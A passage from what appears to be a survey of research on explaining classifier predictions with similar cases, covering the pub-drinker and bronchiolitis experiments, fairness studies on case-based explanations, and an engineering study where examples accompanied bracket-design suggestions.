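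Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 330 people recruited online. Each person estimated either house prices or salaries, using one to four examples at a time. One group saw only the examples. The other groups also saw a linear formula fitted to the examples, adjustments made in a single step, or the full trace. For each item, participants gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the true value, and the researchers used its midpoint as the estimate.

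People who saw the trace made smaller errors than the other groups (p < 0.0001) and gave narrower ranges (p = 0.0008). The other three groups did not differ significantly from one another, so the formula and the single-step adjustments added little to the plain examples. Errors fell when people saw two examples instead of one, and rose between three and four. Although people did better with the trace, the groups' ratings of helpfulness did not differ significantly.

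Participants in these tasks estimated values rather than accepting or rejecting a suggested class, and everyone saw at least one example, so the study can't show whether an example is better than none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the method could work for classification by following the probability of a class instead of a price. For the drinker, it might show the probability of "over the limit" rising as the other man's 6.5 units become 8. But a recorded outcome is only "over" or "under", so the trace would have to start from the model's own probability for the example. It would lose an advantage of the house valuation, which starts from a real sale price.

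Five property professionals who looked at the method liked its small steps, which resemble their own practice. One objected that the houses in between have no real market prices, so relying on them could add uncertainty. The trace reintroduces some invented items, which using stored examples was supposed to avoid.

### The case against case-based explanation

Dodge (2022) makes the strongest general criticism of these methods in *Position: The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, arguing that designers should not explain a model with similar cases unless the model is a nearest-neighbour classifier or something close to it. Part of his evidence is that people in several experiments rated such explanations as less fair than others, but most of his argument is about what people can learn from a similar case.

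Dodge begins with soundness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the model. "You are over the limit because this similar man was" is roughly true of a nearest-neighbour classifier. A neural network does not use the similar man's record when it makes a prediction, so Dodge considers the explanation misleading for that model, even if the record is accurate and the prediction is correct.

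His next objection is that the same distance can mean different things in different places. In the pub data, two men who match in everything else have a similarity of 0.995 whether they drank 6 and 6.5 units or 15 and 15.5. But the first pair is on opposite sides of the decision boundary, while the second pair is far beyond it.

Missing features make distances even less reliable. Dodge discusses an explanation of a car insurance decision that describes a previous customer, Claire, giving her age, driving experience, monthly mileage and the accident she later had. The records don't include how much she drinks or how willing she is to take risks. Adding those features could make her a poor match and another customer a good one. In chess, by contrast, the position of the pieces captures nearly everything relevant, so similar positions are more likely to call for similar moves.

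Dodge accepts that missing features probably weaken every kind of explanation, but he expects them to weaken case-based ones most. This seems right when case-based explanations are compared with ones such as "the model would have decided differently if you were 35". That statement is true of the model no matter how incomplete the records are, but the claim that Claire resembles the customer may be false.

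An explanation can also give users evidence against the prediction it is meant to support. In an earlier experiment, Dodge and his co-authors generated explanations for a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. One explanation reported that the training data contained ten people identical to the defendant, Iliana, and that six of them had reoffended, which is only weak support for predicting that she would. For 16% of the test items, fewer than half of the people with identical features had the predicted label.

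Even when the neighbours agree, Dodge regards them as weak evidence that a model is fit for its purpose, which is what a person assessing it usually wants to know. One example can't prove that. A single bad example doesn't prove the model unfit either, since a classifier that is right 99.9% of the time still makes some mistakes.

Finally, the designer must still have the training data and be allowed to show it. Removing names may not hide who the examples describe. If the app tells the man at the party about another man of 80 kg who drank six units on an empty stomach that evening, their friends may well know who it was. Dodge asks whether, when a robot botches a customer's delivery, the customer should be able to get information about other people's deliveries.

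He prefers explanations that describe the decision boundary, for example by changing one feature of the query at a time and reporting whether the prediction changes. He says case-based explanations essentially ignore the boundary. This criticism is fair for displays of the nearest cases, but less so for methods that deliberately pick a case near the boundary or on the other side of it.

### How far the available replies go

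Twin systems offer a partial answer on soundness and distance, because they take their measure of similarity from the model. When the model's score is a sum of contributions, as in the network with two hidden nodes, the scores of two cases can't differ by more than their contributions do in total:

$$|s(X)-s(Q)|\le\sum_j|c_j(X)-c_j(Q)|$$

Here *s* is the model's score. The query in that example scored 1.82, which is 0.32 above the boundary, so any case whose contributions differ from the query's by less than 0.32 in total must be on the same side. This kind of distance has a definite meaning if the user also knows how far the query is from the boundary, but displays of similar cases rarely show that.

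The explanation is still not fully sound, because the network reached its answer without comparing the case with the example. The example does more to justify the answer than to show how the network produced it. The designer could avoid a false claim by writing, for instance, "the model treats this case in a similar way" instead of "because of this case", but users may still read the example as a reason for the answer.

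Using the model to measure similarity can also make the example harder to understand. Weerts and colleagues point out that two cases with similar SHAP values can have different feature values. The model may treat a heavy man who drank a lot like a light woman who drank less, and the user may see no resemblance between them.

Measuring distance by feature contributions also doesn't help with the 16% of items in Dodge's experiment. Those comparisons used people with identical recorded features, so a model that uses only those features computes the same contributions for all of them. Their distance from the query is zero by any such measure, so a better measure can't remove the disagreement. The disagreement must have another cause, perhaps unrecorded features, chance, or an error by the model.

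Another reply, based on the fraud-alert system, is that disagreement among the neighbours is useful. If most people identical to Iliana did not reoffend, whoever is deciding her case should probably know that before accepting the prediction. The disagreement that Dodge describes as a failure of the explanation may be a correct warning about the prediction.

But the warning can be false. If only three people match the defendant exactly and one of them reoffended, the model may still be right to predict that she will, because it has also learned from hundreds of people who differ from her slightly. The user needs to know how many neighbours there are and how often the model is wrong when their outcomes conflict with its prediction. The simulated analyst needed about 20 neighbours, which suggests that one conflicting case is seldom enough.

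The reply also works only if the program can show neighbours whose class differs from its suggestion. Explanation-oriented retrieval and KLEOR both choose an example from the predicted class, so the example matches the suggestion whether or not the suggestion is right. A designer who wants to warn users of a possible error has to retrieve the nearest cases regardless of class and show their true outcomes.

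Using neighbours as a warning also means conceding much of Dodge's point about soundness. Weerts and colleagues say they aim to provide evidence on whether a prediction is reasonable rather than to explain it. Their display is closer to a second opinion, and the analyst could use it without knowing anything about how the model works.

Neither reply addresses privacy. Fraud analysts can look at other customers' transactions as part of their job, but a customer who wants to know why the bank blocked a payment generally can't. The people with the most at stake in a decision may therefore be unable to see the cases that would help them question it.

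## Whether people find examples convincing and fair

In some experiments, mostly on predictions about alcohol and illness, people found similar cases more convincing than other explanations. But people rated similar cases the least fair type of explanation in other experiments, mostly on decisions about insurance, loans and criminal defendants.

### The Dublin experiments

In 2003, Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey, the Dublin researchers who worked on the pub problem, showed 37 people predictions that a drinker was over or under the limit. Some predictions came with a similar case, some with a rule, and some with no explanation. A rule might be that anyone who drinks more than seven units in two hours is over the limit. People found the predictions significantly more convincing with a case than with a rule. In their 2021 survey, *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, Gates and Leake write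 that they believe this was the first experiment to test past cases as explanations on human subjects.

The group then asked what gives users confidence in a system. In *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right*, Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle (2005) added to the similar case a short text about how it differed from the query and an estimate of how likely the prediction was to be correct. When the estimate fell below a threshold, the program also showed a case with the opposite outcome and described how the features of both cases affected the classification.

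As the title suggests, the researchers concluded that being right matters. They also found that notes of caution seemed to reduce users' confidence, though this result is preliminary because only 12 people took part. The drop in confidence is not necessarily bad, because the program gave warnings when it was unsure, and users should be less confident then. The warnings would do harm if they led people to reject correct predictions, or to doubt the system when it had good reason to be sure. A designer who wanted only to raise confidence would remove the warnings even if they were useful.

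*An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System* (Doyle and Cunningham, 2006) describes the largest of the Dublin projects, a hospital program that advised doctors whether to admit children with bronchiolitis or send them home. The program supported its recommendation with a past patient, a text comparing the two children, and a statement of its confidence. Doyle and Cunningham concluded that such explanations made the system more useful to doctors.

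In a sample of the printouts the doctors read, the program recommended admitting a child, and its example was an older child whom the hospital had admitted despite a better response to treatment. The group had designed its retrieval method to produce this kind of *a fortiori* argument. The text then listed points against the comparison. Before treatment, the new patient had had more oxygen in the blood and less laboured breathing than the child in the example. The text also listed the new patient's heart rate after treatment as lower, although the printout gives 129 for both children.

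Doyle's group also asked people whether they preferred an example chosen in this way or the nearest neighbour. *Cases are King* (Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, 2023) reports that people preferred the specially chosen case for bronchiolitis, but not for the pub problem or a third medical problem. The group suspected this was because bronchiolitis is more complex, which makes it harder to see which way a feature pushes the outcome. It is easy to tell what an extra drink does, so a user of the pub app may be able to work out the argument from the nearest case alone.

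Sources differ on how many doctors were involved. Gates and Leake report 106 experts in one part of the hospital evaluation and 14 in another. But Walsh, Doyle and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool*, had 12 clinicians and two specialists rate the same program's output for 109 patients. The figure of 106 may be a number of patients, in which case the evidence would come from far fewer doctors than reported.

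Walsh and colleagues wanted to know whether specialists could stand in for ordinary users when a designer tests such a program. The 12 clinicians had treated the children themselves, while the specialists worked from the records. Everyone rated, on a five-point scale, whether they agreed with the recommendation and whether the example and the text were useful. The researchers then measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and corrects for chance:

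$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{agreement expected by chance}}{1-\text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

| Raters compared | Recommendation | Usefulness of the example | Usefulness of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating clinicians and specialist 1 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Treating clinicians and specialist 2 | 0.53 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
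| Specialist 1 and specialist 2 | 0.56 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

The doctors agreed moderately about what to do with the child, but the two specialists agreed no more than expected by chance about whether the example was useful. Some of this disagreement may come from how generously each doctor rated, since the treating clinicians consistently gave higher scores than the specialists. Even so, the result weakens any claim about good examples that relies on one expert's opinion, and the group's earlier test of its retrieval method relied on one expert.

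The hospital study also can't show whether the examples improved anyone's decisions. To avoid influencing treatment, the researchers held back each printout until the clinician's next shift, after the decision to admit or discharge the child.

### Four ways of showing the nearest case

Twenty years after the first Dublin experiment, Gates and colleagues used the pub problem again to study how best to present a case. They recruited 110 people and analysed the 89 who correctly completed all 12 trials. About 90% had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 37% said they could write AI code. The classifier was a nearest-neighbour program that stored the cases of 85 drinkers and weighted five features equally: sex, frame size, amount drunk, meal and duration.

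In each trial, the participant received a description of someone's visit to a bar and entered the details. The program predicted whether the person was over the limit and explained its prediction in one of four ways:

- the nearest case alone
- the nearest case with a small table of its similarities to and differences from the query
- the nearest case with the same kind of comparison written out in sentences
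- the nearest case over the limit and the nearest case under it, side by side.

The last display paired the same-class example with the nearest unlike neighbour as a counterexample. Each participant saw each display three times. After every trial, they rated from 1 to 5 whether the explanation gave good information for assessing the system's decision, whether it was convincing, and whether they expected to trust the system's future decisions.

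The researchers also varied how much of the retrieval people could see. One group of 26 entered all the features at once and then got a prediction. The other two groups answered questions one at a time. For one group of 30, a decision tree set the order, and the questions stopped when a single best match remained. The other group, of 33, answered questions about alcohol and food first, because these were the best individual predictors. The researchers expected the questions to make the system more transparent and so raise the ratings.

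They found no such effect, and no difference between the two orders of questions. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Gates and colleagues find the result encouraging for systems in which a neural network judges similarity, because users may not mind that they can't see how the program found the case. If so, high ratings are also weak evidence that the similarity measure is sensible.

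The display did affect ratings, and the counterexample, a pair of opposing cases, was rated lowest. The table below shows how much higher the average rating was for each of the other displays, on the five-point scale. The figures are the midpoints of the paper's confidence intervals, which adjust for how similar the nearest case was and whether the prediction was wrong.

| Display | Good information | Convincing | Trust |
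|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest case alone | +0.25 | +0.30 | +0.26 |
| Nearest case with table | +0.38 | +0.36 | +0.30 |
| Nearest case with text | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.26 |

All nine differences are statistically significant, some only narrowly. Without the adjustment, two are not significant: the nearest case alone on good information, and the case with text on convincingness. The three displays without a counterexample did not differ significantly from one another, so the extra table and text had no clear benefit over the nearest case alone.

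The differences are modest. In the group that entered all the features at once, 58% of people rated the nearest case alone as more convincing, on average, than the opposing pair, 15% rated the pair higher, and the rest rated the two equally. No display had a low average rating.

Gates and colleagues had expected the counterexample to help, since it shows roughly where the limit lies. Participants may have rated it low because they took a similar drinker who was *under* the limit as evidence against the prediction "over". In the earlier bronchiolitis work, too, counterexamples had little effect overall but were useful when people thought the recommendation was wrong.

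The researchers chose the 12 scenarios so that the program would be wrong in about half of them, without telling the participants. Ratings on all three questions varied with whether the prediction was wrong, and ratings for convincingness and trust also varied with how similar the nearest case was. The results suggest that wrong predictions and dissimilar cases got lower ratings, but the paper does not state this definitely.

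If people found the explanations worse when the prediction was wrong, they may have partly noticed the errors. But everyone saw the same 12 scenarios, so the evidence about wrong predictions comes from only about six cases. The drinkers in those cases may have been unusual in some other way that made the explanations look poor.

### Decisions about loans, insurance and defendants

In the experiments where case-based explanations did badly, participants answered questions about justice. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran three experiments in which people read about automated decisions and their explanations. The case-based explanation for car insurance described Claire, the previous customer who later had an accident.

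A year later, *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and Zhang, 2019) used the same four styles of explanation with more than 160 online workers. The experiment used the output of a model trained on real data to predict whether defendants would reoffend, whereas Binns and colleagues had not used a real model. The examples below are based on fragments Dodge gives in his later paper against case-based explanation.

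| Style | What the explanation might say |
|---|---|
| Case-based | Ten people in the training data were identical to the defendant, and six of them reoffended. |
| Demographic | 54% of people with no juvenile offences did not reoffend, compared with 25% of those with at least one. |
| Input influence | Having no previous offences counts strongly against a prediction of reoffending, and having more than ten counts strongly for it. |
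| Sensitivity | If the defendant were aged 30 to 39, the model would predict reoffending. |

People rated case-based explanations worst in both studies. In the experiments by Binns and colleagues, people thought a decision was less appropriate and its process less fair when it was explained in the case-based style than in the sensitivity style. For loans, they also thought the outcome was less deserved. But these differences appeared mainly when the same person saw several styles. When each person saw only one, the scenario affected their ratings so much that it obscured any effect of the explanation.

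Some participants in the reoffending experiment said they gave low ratings because they learned little from the cases about how the algorithm reached its conclusion. Others thought there were too few people identical to the defendant, or that too small a share of them had reoffended. One objected that the defendant "was compared to only 22 other identical individuals", of whom only slightly more than half had reoffended.

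That objection is sound. If 12 of 22 people reoffended, the true rate among people like them could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 75%. The participant could see that the evidence was weak because the explanation gave the numbers.

A low fairness rating may mean that an explanation helped people notice unfairness. Dodge and colleagues distinguish between fairness problems that affect a whole model and those that appear when the model treats particular cases differently. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the research, reports that case-based and sensitivity explanations were better at exposing differences in fairness between individual cases. Demographic and input-influence explanations made people more confident that they understood the model, which led them to rate it as fairer. A court that chose the style with the highest fairness ratings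 might therefore make unfair treatment of an individual harder to see.

### A comparison with six other kinds of explanation

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) compared cases with a wider range of alternatives. They recruited 286 people online and assigned each to one of eight conditions, so about 36 people saw each kind of explanation. Participants read short stories about imaginary people and answered a multiple-choice question about each story, such as what the person would probably do next. A virtual agent suggested an answer. In the main part of the experiment, its suggestions were correct for nine of the 14 stories.

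In the case-based condition, the agent showed three short earlier stories with their answers. Other groups saw a sentence naming the most relevant feature, a table of feature scores, a small decision tree, or a sentence saying what would have to change for the second most likely answer to be right. Two groups saw a percentage for each answer, described either as its probability or as the share of experts who had voted for it. The last group saw no explanation. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand and tested them beforehand, and the study involved no real classifier.

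Afterwards, participants rated the agent's explanations on 30 statements, for a total score between 30 and 210. The sentence about what would have to change scored 177 on average, the similar cases 172, no explanation 158, and the table of probabilities 145. The similar cases scored significantly higher than the probabilities, but only the sentence about what would have to change scored significantly higher than no explanation.

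The cases also had the highest average trust, at 66.2 compared with 63.1 for no explanation, but trust did not differ significantly between conditions. The conditions did not differ significantly either in how many right or wrong suggestions people accepted, how accurate people were, or how long they took.

These results probably show cases at their best, because the explanations were handmade. A program searching real records might not have found examples as apt. The participants also saw three cases at a time, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what one case would do.

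### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies asking different questions. The Dublin researchers asked whether explanations were convincing, while Binns and colleagues asked about justice. A driver might be convinced that people like Claire have more accidents and still think it unfair to pay a higher premium because of what Claire did. Nobody asked whether it was fair to compare the drinkers in the pub experiments with one another. That would have been an odd question, because a breathalyser can show whether someone is over the limit regardless of what anyone thinks they deserve.

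The strength of the comparison also differs between domains. Two men of the same weight who drink the same amount in the same time will usually have similar blood alcohol levels, so one is good evidence about the other. An accident depends much more on chance. If one in ten drivers like Claire has an accident in a given year, the insurer could find nine similar customers who had no accident for every one who did, and could support either conclusion with a real case. The concerns that participants raised with Binns and colleagues included arbitrariness and generalisation, and an explanation that cites a single customer's accident is open to both.

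Whether people accept examples may depend more on the purpose of the decision than on whether they are the ones being judged. The explanation about Claire speaks to the customer directly, calling Claire "a similar case to yours". But the people in the reoffending experiment were judging someone else, and they also rated cases as the least fair. Doctors judge someone else too, and some found cases useful. A doctor compares two children to decide what care one of them needs, whereas a court that compares two defendants may punish one of them for what the other did.

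How well cases do also depends on which explanations they are compared with. They did better than rules in the pub experiment and better than tables of probabilities in Silva and colleagues' experiment. In the fairness experiments, they did worse than the sensitivity style, which told people what would have changed the decision. Silva and colleagues gave their highest-scoring group a similar kind of information, but its lead over the cases was small and not significant. Silva and colleagues showed each person only one kind of explanation, and Binns and colleagues found that style had little effect when they did the same. An app would normally show only one kind too, so the low ratings cases got when people compared several styles may exaggerate how much the app's users would object.

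The last difference is that the explanation in the reoffending experiment counted cases without describing any of them. Someone who reads that six of ten identical people reoffended can see that four did not. If the program had described just one of the six, readers would not have learned about those four, and nobody could have complained that the percentage was too low. One case is weaker evidence than ten, but it may not look weaker. Still, percentages can't fully explain the low ratings, because people also gave low ratings to the style that described an individual, Claire.

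These experiments differ in several ways, so they can't show how much each factor contributed. The difference between asking about conviction and asking about fairness is the most certain, because it doesn't depend on comparing ratings across studies.

### Why a convincing example need not improve judgement

Examples can help people judge a classifier's suggestions only if they are more convincing when the suggestions are right than when they are wrong. A higher average rating doesn't show this, because a well-chosen example can also support a wrong suggestion, as in the pub problem.

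In the experiment by Silva and colleagues, when the agent suggested a wrong answer, the researchers wrote an explanation that supported it. People who rated the explanations highly also tended to trust the agent, with a correlation of 0.56. The ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the number of questions people answered correctly, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation in how participants ranked. Even that small correlation may partly reflect people following an agent that was usually right.

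The pub experiment with four displays raises the same problem. About half of the program's predictions in the 12 trials were wrong, which is no better than a coin toss. Yet for every display, participants' average rating of how much they trusted its future decisions was above the middle of the scale. They had seen the evidence for each prediction and, on average, found it fairly convincing.

The counterexample's low ratings are therefore weak evidence against it. Suppose a user sees 100 suggestions, half of them right, and accepts a suggestion whenever the explanation convinces them. With the nearest case alone, they accept 40 right suggestions and 35 wrong ones. They also reject the other 15 wrong ones, so they make 55 correct decisions. With a counterexample added, they accept 37 right suggestions and 23 wrong ones. The explanations now convince them only 60 times instead of 75, but they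 make 64 correct decisions.

The counterexample could also have put people off right predictions more than wrong ones. Gates and colleagues adjusted their averages for wrong predictions, but this adjustment can't show whether the counterexample lowered ratings more for those than for right ones. To find out, an experimenter has to record which suggestions people accept and compare how often they accept right and wrong ones.

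## Showing one example instead of describing the procedure

Nandy and colleagues asked engineers to choose the better of two brackets for lifting a jet engine, while a simulated model suggested one of them. One group also saw a third bracket, which the model ranked equally with its suggestion. The researchers wanted this example to give people some insight into how the model ranks brackets without describing the procedure, because a more complex model's procedure may be impossible to describe. Their study is the most direct test of how a single same-class example affects people's decisions.

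### Two brackets and a suggestion

The brackets come from a contest that General Electric held in 2013. Entrants had to design the lightest bracket that could carry four specified loads without permanently deforming. *SimJEB* (Whalen, Beyene and Mueller, 2021) contains 381 of the designs, with simulations of how far each one bends and where stress builds up. Lighter brackets tend to bend more, so a designer has to trade weight against stiffness.

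Nandy and colleagues ran two experiments with these brackets. In August 2021, 33 people compared brackets on mass and maximum displacement, the furthest that any point of the bracket moves under any of the loads. In November 2023, 57 people also considered a third objective, the time it takes to print the bracket in metal. About half of them saw examples. All participants had taken at least one university course in structural or solid mechanics, but most were students, and only three of the 57 said they were working professionals.

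Each person made 30 choices. They could rotate 3D models of the two brackets, look at a picture of how each one bent, and compare the objectives on a graph. The researchers told them that the suggestions came from an optimisation model trained on many designs and might not always be right. In fact there was no trained model. The researchers had ranked all the brackets beforehand and used the ranks to decide what to suggest:

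- For 15 pairs, the suggestion was the bracket with the better rank.
- For six pairs, it was the bracket with the worse rank.
- For nine pairs, the two brackets had the same rank and the suggestion was arbitrary.

So 21 pairs had a right answer, and the suggestion was right for 15 of them, or 71%.

People in the group with examples saw one more 3D model beside each pair. The instructions described it as "an example of a similar design that would be suggested". Clicking it opened a graph of its mass, displacement and printing time.

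### How the model ranked the brackets

The researchers used a method called non-dominated sorting. One design *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. When lower values are better, as they are here, *X* dominates *Y* if

$$x_i\le y_i\ \text{for every objective } i,\quad\text{and}\quad x_i<y_i\ \text{for at least one}$$

The program first finds every design that no other design dominates. These form the first rank, also called the Pareto front. The program sets them aside, finds the designs that no other remaining design dominates, and puts those in the second rank. It repeats this until every design has a rank. The table shows the result for six made-up designs.

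| Design | Mass | Displacement | Designs that dominate it | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | None | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | None | 1 |
| C | 4 | 1 | None | 1 |
| D | 3 | 4 | B | 2 |
| E | 5 | 2 | C | 2 |
| F | 5 | 5 | A, B, C, D, E | 3 |

B is lighter than D and bends less, so D can't be in the first rank. The same goes for C and E. Once A, B and C are removed, nothing left dominates D or E, and F comes last. On the real brackets, the sorting produced 21 ranks with two objectives and 11 with three. In pairs with a right answer, the two brackets were at least four ranks apart.

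A design can rank higher without being better in every respect. A ranks above E, but neither dominates the other, because A is much lighter and E bends much less. An engineer who cares most about bending could reasonably choose E, but that choice counts as a mistake under this ranking. The researchers describe the objectives as equally weighted, but the sorting gives no objective priority over the others and doesn't weigh or add them.

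A design's rank also depends on the rest of the collection. Suppose a new design has a mass of 1 and a displacement of 4, so it dominates both A and D. A then falls to the second rank, level with D, and the choice between them no longer has a right answer, although neither design has changed. The ranking compared all 381 brackets, but participants saw only two at a time, or three with the example.

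### What one example leaves open

Suppose the model suggests B over F and shows C as its example. The participant can see the mass and displacement of all three designs and may try to work out what makes a design good enough to suggest. The true rule is that a design must belong to the first rank, but at least two simpler rules fit just as well.

| Design | First rank (the true rule) | Displacement of 3 or less | Mass plus displacement of 5 or less |
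|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | No | No | No |
| E | No | Yes | No |
| F | No | No | No |

All three rules accept B and C and reject F, so nothing on the screen distinguishes the rules. But the displacement rule misclassifies both A and E, and the sum rule misclassifies A. Someone who had chosen the displacement rule would expect the model to suggest E rather than A, and would mistake its correct suggestion of A for an error.

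In *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) define the learner's version space as the set of all rules that fit the examples so far. For these six designs, assume the participant knows that a good design can't turn bad by becoming lighter or bending less. The suggestion of B over F then leaves 12 ways to divide the other four designs into good and bad. Showing C reduces the 12 to eight, only one of which is right. To rule out the other seven, the app would also have to show A as good and D and E as bad. More examples from the first rank can't replace D and E, because they don't show where the first rank ends.

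Zhu and colleagues show how much the choice of examples matters when the rule is a single threshold on a scale from 0 to 1. A teacher who knows the threshold can show a learner where it is to within 0.001 with two items, one just below it and one just above. A learner who gets random items would need about 1,000 for the same precision. The engineers got one random item with each suggestion, always from the same rank as the suggestion.

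Participants saw 30 examples over the session, so in principle they could have narrowed down the rule as they went. But six of the suggestions were wrong, and nobody told them which. Neither acceptance nor accuracy changed significantly from earlier choices to later ones.

A random example can even favour a wrong rule. Suppose a participant considers only the three rules in the table and thinks them equally likely. Under the true rule, a random example other than B will be A or C, so C has a 50% chance of appearing. Under the displacement rule, it will be C or E, so C again has a 50% chance. Under the sum rule, C is the only other good design, so it is certain to appear. By Bayes's rule, seeing C should therefore make the participant think the sum rule twice as likely as the true one.

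The error grows if the participant believes that somebody picked the example to be helpful. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017) describes a model of this kind of reasoning from earlier research on teaching. The teacher favours examples that will lead the student to the right concept, and the student takes this into account:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(e\mid c)\propto P_{\text{student}}(c\mid e)^{\alpha},\qquad P_{\text{student}}(c\mid e)\propto P_{\text{teacher}}(e\mid c)\,P(c)$$

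Here *e* is the example, *c* is the concept, and α is how strongly the teacher prefers the most useful examples. Only the true rule accepts A, so a helpful teacher with that rule in mind would usually show A (four times out of five with α = 1). If the teacher shows C instead, the sum rule becomes five times as likely as the true one. Few people reason this precisely, but it is natural to assume that an app shows a "similar design" for a reason.

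A program can also choose examples on this principle. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) describes a method that simulates a learner and selects the examples most likely to lead that learner to the model's classification. In its experiments, four selected images represented about 100,000 training images. For the six designs, this method would choose A over C because A rules out both simpler rules. A would not rule out other wrong rules, such as "mass of 4 or less", which includes D.

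An example can also support a suggestion without revealing the rule, as the example of the man who drank 6.5 units did in the pub problem. For a suggested bracket, such an example would be another bracket that is worse in every respect but still good enough to suggest. A bracket of the same rank can't be worse in every respect, because the suggested bracket would then dominate it. If it is heavier, it must be better on some other objective.

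### What changed when people saw examples

Very little changed. The table gives the median participant in each of the two groups from November 2023.

| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions followed, where there was a right answer | 62% | 62% |
| Better bracket chosen | 76% | 75% |
| Right suggestions followed | 76% | 73% |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 67% | 83% |
| Arbitrary suggestions followed | 45% | 44% |
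| Participant's estimate of the model's accuracy | 70% | 60% |

The researchers also fitted two statistical models to the individual choices, one predicting whether the person followed the suggestion and the other whether they chose the better bracket. Both models accounted for differences between people and between pairs of brackets. Seeing an example had no significant effect in either model.

Each person saw only six wrong suggestions, so the rise from 67% to 83% in wrong suggestions rejected is the difference between rejecting four and rejecting five. The participants in the 2021 experiment, who judged different pairs, also rejected a median of 83% without seeing any examples. Nandy and colleagues take the rise as a slight indication that examples may help mainly with bad suggestions. They add that this won't improve overall accuracy if people also start rejecting good ones.

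Medians for different measures can come from different people, so the table doesn't describe a typical participant. In the group with examples, someone who matched the medians for right and wrong suggestions would have followed 11 of the 15 right ones and one of the six wrong ones. That is 12 of 21, or 57%, but the group's median for all suggestions was 62%.

The gap in estimated accuracy is also small. People answered in steps of 10 percentage points, and the medians are one step apart. Any answer from 50% to 80% would have been fair, depending on whether the person counted the arbitrary suggestions as wrong or right.

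When the researchers asked whether the examples had helped explain the suggestions, 15 people said yes and 14 said no. One of the 14 wrote that "there was little correlation between the examples and the part".

### Were people using the suggestions?

Engineers followed 62% of the model's suggestions. Nandy and colleagues compared this with an expected 71% and concluded that the engineers underused the model's advice. Someone who always picked the better bracket would follow 71% of the suggestions, agreeing with the model on 15 of the 21 pairs.

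People who make mistakes will usually fall short of 71% even if they have nothing against the model. Take someone who never looks at the suggestions and picks the better bracket 76% of the time. They will agree with about 76% of the right suggestions and 24% of the wrong ones:

$$\frac{15\times0.76+6\times0.24}{21}\approx0.61$$

Both groups did almost exactly this, so the shortfall may show only that people misjudged some of the brackets, which is already clear from the accuracy figures.

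Reaching 71% would not have proved good judgement either, because an acceptance rate is a poor measure of accuracy. Someone who followed 15 of the 21 suggestions could have been right about all 21, or about only nine if they had followed all six wrong ones.

A better measure would include only the choices where the person and the model disagree, as Guo and colleagues' does. Nobody can calculate it for the bracket experiments, because participants did not choose a bracket before seeing the suggestion. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, defend showing the suggestion from the start because many real decisions don't begin with an unaided answer, and people who have given one may cling to it. But the experimenter then can't tell whether the suggestion influenced a participant or matched what they would have chosen anyway.

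The nine arbitrary suggestions give some evidence of influence, because the model's ranking gave no reason to prefer either bracket. A person who ignored them would match about half. In 2021, the median participant followed 78%, so people were clearly using the suggestions for some choices, especially when the two brackets differed widely and the trade-off was hard to assess. In 2023, with three objectives, neither group differed significantly from 50%. Nandy and colleagues think that two objectives may have given people too little basis for choosing, so they followed the suggestion. With a third objective, many participants ranked the objectives by importance and followed their own ranking.

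The 2023 figure is sensitive to how the designs are ranked, though. The researchers repeated the ranking with a tolerance, so that designs very close to a front joined it. The number of arbitrary suggestions fell from nine to four with a tolerance of 1% of each objective's range, and rose to 11 with 5%. People followed more than half of the arbitrary suggestions under one tolerance and less than half under the other. Under both, they followed fewer suggestions than the error-free judge did.

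An example can't affect someone who ignores the suggestion it explains. In 2021, people had followed too few of the right suggestions and too many of the arbitrary ones, so the researchers were particularly interested in whether examples would change how people treated each kind. By 2023, people no longer followed too many arbitrary suggestions, even without examples. Both groups' results are close to what people would have produced if they had ignored the model, although some participants wrote that they had used the suggestions to confirm a choice or make a final decision. An example might have more effect in a task where people depend on the model.

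### Did the examples have a fair chance?

In the instructions, the researchers called each example a similar design, but they had picked it at random from the brackets with the same rank as the suggestion. With three objectives, the median rank held 27 brackets and the largest held 88. The two brackets in each pair had the same general shape, but the example could have any shape. Whalen and colleagues sorted the brackets into six shape categories, from solid blocks to slender beams, and found all six in the first rank for mass and displacement. So a participant comparing two blocks might have seen a slender beam presented as similar. Its graph would have looked different too, because distinct designs of the same rank always trade one objective against another. The complaint about little correlation between the example and the part was fair, given how the researchers chose the examples.

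The result is therefore weak evidence about examples that a program chooses because they are close to the query or near the decision boundary. It also can't show whether a more accurate label, such as "another design that ranks equally", would have helped.

The engineers often put strength first, so some of their disagreement with the model did not come from a lack of understanding. Many rejected the right suggestion when it was lighter and quicker to print but bent more. This priority was sensible, since they had read that the bracket stays on the engine in flight. The original contest similarly made strength a requirement and asked for the lightest bracket that met it.

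Whalen and colleagues explain that maximum displacement measures a part's stiffness, not its strength, and that a metal part fails when the stress at some point in it gets too high. Some participants judged the brackets by how stress was distributed, which the model did not consider.

One person in the group with examples correctly worked out that the model weighted all the factors equally. This participant still had a lower accuracy score, probably because they followed their own priorities. The explanation may have helped them understand the model without making them more likely to accept its suggestions. But putting strength first did not always lead to a low score. One of the most accurate participants without examples, at 90%, also considered displacement the most important objective. When all three objectives differed widely, this person checked the suggestion and followed it if it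 made sense.

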